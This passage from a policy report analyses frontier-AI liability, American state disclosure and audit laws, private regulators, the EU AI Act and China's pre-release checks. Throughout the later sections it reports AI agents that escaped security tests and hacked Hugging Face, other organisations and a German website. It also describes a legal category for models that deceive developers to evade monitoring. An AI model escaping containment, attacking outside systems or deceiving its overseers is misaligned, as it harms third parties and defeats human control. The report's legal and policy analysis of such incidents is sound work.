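Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators pay no premium for damage above it. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima accident would cost more than 13 trillion yen, then well over $100 billion. A comparable American accident would leave most of the loss with victims or taxpayers. Defenders reply that victims get quick and certain payment, and that a bankrupt operator could not have paid the rest. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that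 the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor, though such estimates depend on the assumed likelihood of a severe accident.

Some of this design would suit AI. If the developer were responsible, victims would not have to trace fault through a chain of companies. A second layer would give each developer a stake in its rivals' safety, as it does for nuclear operators. Five large developers paying up to $20 billion each could raise $100 billion, six times the nuclear total.

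Other parts of the nuclear insurance scheme would be harder to copy for AI. Investigators can usually tell which reactor leaked, but they may never learn which model wrote a piece of malicious software. A reactor stays in one place under a federal licence, while anyone can copy an open-weight model. American law also could not easily make a Chinese developer contribute. Finally, nuclear insurers can rely on a government agency to license and inspect the plants they cover, and AI insurers would have no such agency.

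The cap itself would affect AI companies differently from nuclear operators. A small electricity company could never have paid $16 billion alone, so the nuclear scheme increased the money available to victims. Anthropic could pay several times that amount. In the example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a $16 billion cap would reduce the expected liability of a developer with $200 billion from $20 million to $1.6 million. The developer would then spend at most $800,000 on a safeguard worth $50 million to society.

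Trout accepts a cap on liability if it is high enough, because he doubts that raising damages beyond a certain level would make developers much more careful. He has also suggested that the government insure losses above what private insurers can cover, charge developers for the risk and spend the money on safety. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether public money should back a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. A premium that reflects the risk would answer part of that objection, but to set it, officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, as a court would in setting Weil's punitive damages.

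## State laws on disclosure, and outside auditors as private regulators

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier AI developers publish their own safety rules and follow them. Illinois will also require developers to hire outside auditors. No American agency inspects frontier AI developers as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects power plants.

### From a duty of care to a duty to disclose

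California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to undergo annual audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

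New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after lawmakers agreed to change it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026.

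### How the shared model works

The three laws use nearly identical definitions. The threshold of 10^26 operations that makes a company a frontier developer includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

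Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer has five main duties:

- It publishes and follows a safety framework, which must also cover the security of model weights and the risks of models that only its staff use.
- When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outsiders played in them.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
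- It reports critical safety incidents to the state.
- It gives staff who handle such risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and does not punish them for warning the authorities.

The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer can black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

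| | California SB 53, as signed in 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred |
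| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
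| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |

Summaries of the Illinois law disagree about its dates. National Law Review lists 2028 as the start date for incident reports and whistleblower protection, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays only the frameworks and audits until that year. The act's threshold of more than 50 people is easy to confuse with the threshold of 100 in SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits.

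New York comes closest to creating a regulator. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office write rules and demand further reports, and requires large developers to pay its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency has no comparably broad power.

California's AI whistleblower rules give strong protection, but only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can sue over retaliation, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Once an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer on another team who found a suppressed test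 result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group of covered employees.

### No required level of safety

None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk. A company could choose a danger threshold so high that no model would cross it, publish that threshold, and comply. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects. New York's law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves less room for vagueness but still lets the company decide what is safe enough.

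A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to narrow its promise to pause is the kind of change these laws allow. The laws stop a company from quietly ignoring a promise still in its framework, but like the risk of a lawsuit, they give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

The fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier example, a developer that promised the $60 million precaution and then skipped it would still save $59 million if California caught it and imposed the maximum penalty for one violation. The developer could lose far more in court, however, because violating a statute can help victims prove negligence. The California and New York laws also preserve duties under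 other law, so complying with them does not shield a developer from liability for breaching those duties.

These laws are easier to defend as a way of collecting information. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. This fits Collingridge's approach to new technology. On this view, the laws should be judged partly by whether they alert officials to important events.

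### The breach that nobody had to report

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar breakouts days later, and that none of these incidents triggered the law.

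The Institute for Law & AI considers the legal position less clear. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three categories require actual harm, such as an injury resulting from stolen model weights or from loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not to deceive, so the exclusion might not apply. But somebody would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than found a weakness in its defences.

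New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because it applies only to reportable incidents. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. If a law mostly limits reporting to incidents that cause injuries or $1 billion of damage, regulators lose that source of warning.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom has signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents as something California had yet to do.

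### Alleged violations so far

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework called for protections against deception and sabotage in models with that rating.

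OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had only substitutes for a definitive test of such independence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI had written the disputed sentence and held the evidence needed to resolve the dispute. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

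In September the group accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the February allegation. By early December the state had not announced a penalty for either allegation.

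SB 53 requires reports to the state but gives it no inspectors, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has pursued the Hugging Face breach by other means. He first opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes this as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. When he filed a public nuisance lawsuit in November, his office complained that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

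### How an audit works in Illinois

Disclosure has limited use if nobody checks it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the tobacco industry as proof that companies can mislead the public even when evidence exists, and concludes that "transparency alone is insufficient". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

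From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but must not make any payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is uncertain whether this rule would stop Anthropic from hiring a firm such as Accenture, with which it already has a large contract.

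The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, which in practice mostly means comparing the company's conduct with its own framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's internal evidence on how independently the model worked, which the Midas Project could not. The auditor could not, however, have declared the framework itself too weak.

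The report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. This goes further than the White House accord, whose auditors report to the company's own board. But state officials who ask for the report may also receive a redacted version.

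An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can sue if the report shows that the developer broke its framework, and the maximum penalties are the same as for other violations, according to the law firm Hunton. The developer can keep its model on the market in the meantime. Investors, customers and victims' lawyers will be able to read the published findings, and their reaction may worry a company more than the fine.

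Illinois is the only state to require such audits by statute. Tom's Hardware reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing frontier models without third-party oversight (*California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

### Private regulators with a government licence

An Illinois auditor applies rules that the developer wrote. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed giving outsiders a larger role, with private regulators writing the detailed rules as well as checking compliance.

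The government would decide which companies need oversight and what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It would license private regulators that could show their methods would achieve those results. Every company covered would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would supervise these regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

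Hadfield and Clark argue that officials lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, while self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. Under private regulators, a legislature would set the goal without having to know how to reach it. The regulators could pay for scarce experts and would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting it.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A public body would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. A developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose this protection, and the public body could revoke the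 licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

Ball's shield would cover only misuse by customers, unlike the one in Illinois's SB 3444. It would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face, because no customer misused the model. But it could cover a terrorist's use of a model to make a pathogen, one of the harms that most concern supporters of regulation.

The running example shows why a developer might join. If the $10 billion accident would result from a customer's misuse, a careful developer under strict liability expects to pay $80 million, made up of $60 million for the precaution and $20 million for the remaining risk. If a certifier requires the precaution, a certified developer spends $60 million on it and owes nothing if the accident happens, so it would pay up to $20 million for the certificate. Under negligence, a careful developer should owe nothing anyway, and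 the certificate mainly saves it from guessing what a court will consider reasonable.

A lenient certifier that granted the same protection without requiring the precaution would save the developer another $60 million. The public would then face $100 million of expected harm, with little prospect of compensation from the developer. Hadfield and Clark's plan would give companies a similar incentive to choose the least demanding regulator. Both proposals therefore depend on the government being able to identify and remove bad private regulators.

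A government could tell a good private regulator from a bad one for driverless cars, which have enough crashes to compare. This is much harder for catastrophes. Suppose one private regulator's methods leave a 1% chance of a disaster with each new model and another's leave a 0.2% chance. After ten models, the worse regulator would have about a 90% chance of having had no disasters, against 98% for the better one. The government would have to judge their methods directly, which requires the expertise that these schemes were meant to supply.

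### Who pays the auditor, and what counts as passing

Credit-rating agencies are the usual warning about using private auditors as regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage-backed securities they created, and a high rating had legal value because financial regulations relied on ratings. The US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

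AI auditing would share several of these features. Developers would choose and pay the auditors, mistakes might stay hidden for years, and there would be very few customers. An auditor with five clients of equal size could lose a fifth of its income by offending one. Under Ball's plan, a certificate would also be legally valuable, as a high rating was. An Illinois audit gives developers no immunity, so they have less to gain from a lenient auditor.

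Better rules on payment can make auditors more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

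Illinois could copy much of this arrangement. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself. Having a second team repeat the measurements would be harder, because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is in the way a meter measures a chimney's emissions.

This lack of agreed standards is the more basic problem. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. The "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois requires cover how to conduct an audit, not how safe an AI model should be. An honest auditor could therefore find that a developer had followed its framework, even if the framework left a serious danger uncontrolled. The licensed regulators in the other two proposals would have to decide what is safe enough using the same immature tests that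 developers and officials use now. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen the field of organisations that can evaluate models.

### Whether Washington should override the states

The Trump administration wants to replace state rules with a single, lighter national standard, but Congress has resisted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

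An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Preemption requires a federal statute or an agency rule issued under powers Congress has granted, though a court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. Davis Wright Tremaine called the California and New York laws potential "prime targets" for a federal challenge. SB 53 remains in force nearly a year after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as the order, and Illinois and California have since passed further laws.

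Supporters of a national rule point out that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Fifty sets of duties could multiply paperwork without making the model safer, and a large state can in effect set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The federal government also knows more than the states about weapons and foreign attackers. Lawmakers in California and Illinois accept part of this reasoning, since both states prevent their cities from regulating frontier models separately.

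So far the laws are much less of a patchwork than this argument suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three use the same core template, and Hunton suggests that developers build one compliance programme around the strictest requirements. The burden falls on a few companies with revenue above $500 million. The objection will grow stronger if New York uses its power to add rules or more states write their own laws.

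Defenders of state laws argue that the federal government has not offered a substitute. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Springfield Business Journal. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Bonta opposes giving Congress exclusive authority because it has repeatedly gridlocked on data protection and AI. He has still joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models.

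States can also try out different rules. Illinois will find out whether enough qualified auditors exist, and New York will find out whether companies can investigate an incident within 72 hours. But the states all regulate the same few companies, so comparing accidents between states won't reveal which law made models safer.

Whether federal law should replace the state laws depends largely on what it would require. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed adopting SB 53 nationally because it lacks audits, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would combine audits with a uniform standard. The state laws already contain a possible compromise. All three let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has approved as at least substantially equivalent, and Illinois also requires that rule to include comparable audits. Developers could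 then follow one set of federal requirements, but a weaker federal rule would not displace a stricter state one.

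## Statutory regulation in force: the European Union's AI Act, with China for comparison

The European Union has given a public authority more power over frontier developers than any American state has. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to act through its AI Office to demand access to their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so most of the frontier developers it regulates are American or Chinese.

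### Which models pose a "systemic risk"

The Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" by its use and a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" by its capabilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that evaluates job candidates. The software is high-risk, but the model it runs on may pose a systemic risk before anyone has built a product on it.

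The lightest duties apply to all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. The Act also has no equivalent of those states' $500 million revenue test, so the heavier duties can apply to smaller companies.

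A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*). The developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not create such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Kierans and colleagues list the criteria, which include the model's size, autonomy and test results, and whether it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can revise the threshold without proposing a new law, which is useful because better training methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less computation.

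### Four duties, and a code to fill in the details

The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

- It evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- It assesses and reduces systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
- It records serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
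- It protects the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against cyberattack.

The Act does not specify which tests are good enough, how much risk may remain or how many days count as undue delay. Legislators left such details to a Code of Practice, and later to European technical standards, both of which are easier to revise than a statute.

The AI Office led the drafting, which the OECD describes as a multi-stakeholder process. Independent experts wrote the Code and published it in July 2025, after taking comments from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter is built around the safety framework, though, which developers had invented.

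Each signatory to that chapter writes a framework that defines tiers of risk and explains which it considers acceptable. It agrees not to continue developing, releasing or using a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. Before release, it reports to the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

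The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The five-day rule expressly includes cyberattacks, whereas a California official judged that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported in that state.

As in the American states, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. In Europe, however, following its own framework is not enough, because it must also satisfy the Commission that it has assessed and reduced the risk as Article 55 requires.

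Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta has the same legal duties as the others, but it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send non-signatories more requests for information (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not protect a company from investigation or lawsuits, so the Code offers a much weaker inducement than the liability shields proposed in the United States.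 Signing also does not create a legal presumption that the company complies, which only a formal European standard can do.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission can start by asking questions and escalate to imposing fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first step, and the European Commission's official texts of *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out the later ones.

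| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check whether a developer complies with its duties |
| Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Request safeguards against a systemic risk | When an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
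| Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When this is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or fails to take a requested measure |

A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning of a systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry it out. A developer can also offer a voluntary commitment to fix a problem. If the Commission accepts, it can make the commitment legally binding and close the case, much as in European competition cases.

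Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that its strongest power is to impose fines. He understates its powers, since Article 93 allows it to request that a developer withdraw a model. But he is right that the Commission ultimately relies on fines, which are the penalty under these provisions if the developer refuses.

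The Commission may have a second route. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, refer to the AI Office withdrawing or recalling AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. That could apply to a chatbot even if the developer kept the model. Neither route would recover copies of an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, that people had already downloaded.

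Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, at 3% of turnover, would exceed €9 billion. In the running example, a developer saved $60 million by skipping a precaution. If its turnover were $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, and the expected fine would exceed the saving if the developer thought it had more than a 4% chance of paying the maximum. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. The maximum also depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue.

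### A small office with a growing workload

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff across the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

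The AI Office also has limited money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts its funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. The British institute was also freer from ordinary civil service rules, which helped it hire, and at least two AI Office staff left to join it.

In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the Office had too few resources for its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendments added to the workload by giving the Office sole responsibility for many products that developers build on their own models, and for AI within the largest online platforms. Under the amendments, the Commission should also provide adequate staff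 and money, but the normal budget process will determine the amount.

Before August the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI opened a new model to the Commission while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide access to its restricted Mythos model. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but in late July the AI Office and its outside evaluators were still struggling to get access to some frontier models. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access. It is less clear whether 36 people can learn much from the access they get, which is one reason the power to appoint outside experts matters.

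### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Mätzler, who represents developers before the Office, had found its approach very cooperative until then.

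By then the Commission was also looking into the AI agents that had escaped that summer. Soon after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during security tests. A misconfiguration at Irregular, a company that helped with the tests, had given the models real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

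The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. The European Parliament apparently found out later. Brando Benifei, its lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

In early September MLex reported another incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website. The Commission wrote to both companies in October to request details of the breaches and ask whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the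 companies' replies. The Commission has not yet accused either company of breaking the Act.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply to their tests. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for those purposes from the definition of a general-purpose model. Read literally, these provisions mean that a developer has no duties under the Act for a model until it is released, however dangerous the tests.

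One of the Commission's possible answers is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real computers. The companies can reply that they meant the tests to stay contained. Legislators were probably thinking of a company that chooses to test in public, but it would be odd if the law treated a company more leniently for failing to contain a model than for testing it openly.

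Another answer depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might qualify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support, explaining that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. Even so, it is not clear that a company running a hacking test has put a system into service.

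The exemption would be much harder to claim for a model that was already on sale in Europe. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, while The Next Web identifies one of them as Sol, the company's flagship.

The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers to reduce risks arising from a model's "development". Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Developers must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk while they are developing it, which suggests that the Act applies before release. The companies could answer that Article 55 covers only models that meet the Act's definition, and that the definition excludes models still in research.

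OpenAI could also argue in its defence that a fine for what happened in July would be retroactive. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. A fine for the German incident, or for weaknesses that continued into August, might avoid this problem.

The Commission therefore has a plausible case, but no court has ruled on any of these points. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon instead of judging each incident separately. He thinks legislators must change the Act if the exemption covers such tests, because the danger begins when the technology exists, not when a company sells it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the law cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents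 that reach the outside world.

### Cost, delay and political pressure

European companies have complained about the Act at least as loudly as American ones. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in important parts of it. In its July 2026 amendments, the EU acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

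That admission concerns high-risk systems, for which technical standards and national authorities were late. It is not evidence that the duties on frontier models cost too much, and Christoph notes that the amendments left the Commission's powers over those models intact.

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with the rules for frontier models. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment predicted €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, but it came before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models. As a rough illustration, if compliance took 200 specialists at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $100 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but it could ruin a start-up that had crossed the same computing threshold.

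Critics also object to vague words such as "adequate", though the Code reduces this problem for companies that sign it. More precise legislation would have had its own drawbacks, since drafting began before ChatGPT existed and a list of required tests from that period would now be useless. The slow timetable is harder to defend, because the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules on frontier models until more than five years later, by which time AI agents had escaped from tests.

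Pressure from Washington may affect enforcement more than the wording of the Act. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early anyway. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

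Enforcement of the AI Act may follow the pattern of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but Christoph found that none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. He thinks the cases still made platforms take the rules more seriously. At a similar pace, any fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would come in late 2027 or later, several generations after the models that escaped.

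### China's checks before release

China, unlike the EU, requires an official check before the public can use a model. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company offering a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials review the company's documents and test the service before they add it to the public register, so registration works much like a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

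The assessment focuses on a model's output. Technical requirements from February 2024, which led to a national standard the following year, list 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringements of privacy or intellectual property. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

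These numbers make compliance easier to check than the EU's general duties do. But a model that can break into computers could still pass, because the tests mostly measure whether its answers are acceptable to the authorities. The system shows that a government can check hundreds of AI services before release. It is weaker evidence that officials could judge whether a frontier model might cause a catastrophe, because no comparable bank of questions exists for that risk.

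China's measures have a research exemption too. Article 2 excludes companies and institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the measures probably wouldn't cover an agent that escaped from a private test. But in November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which could extend the rules to training and internal testing.

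## A federal regulator with power to stop a model: the American debate

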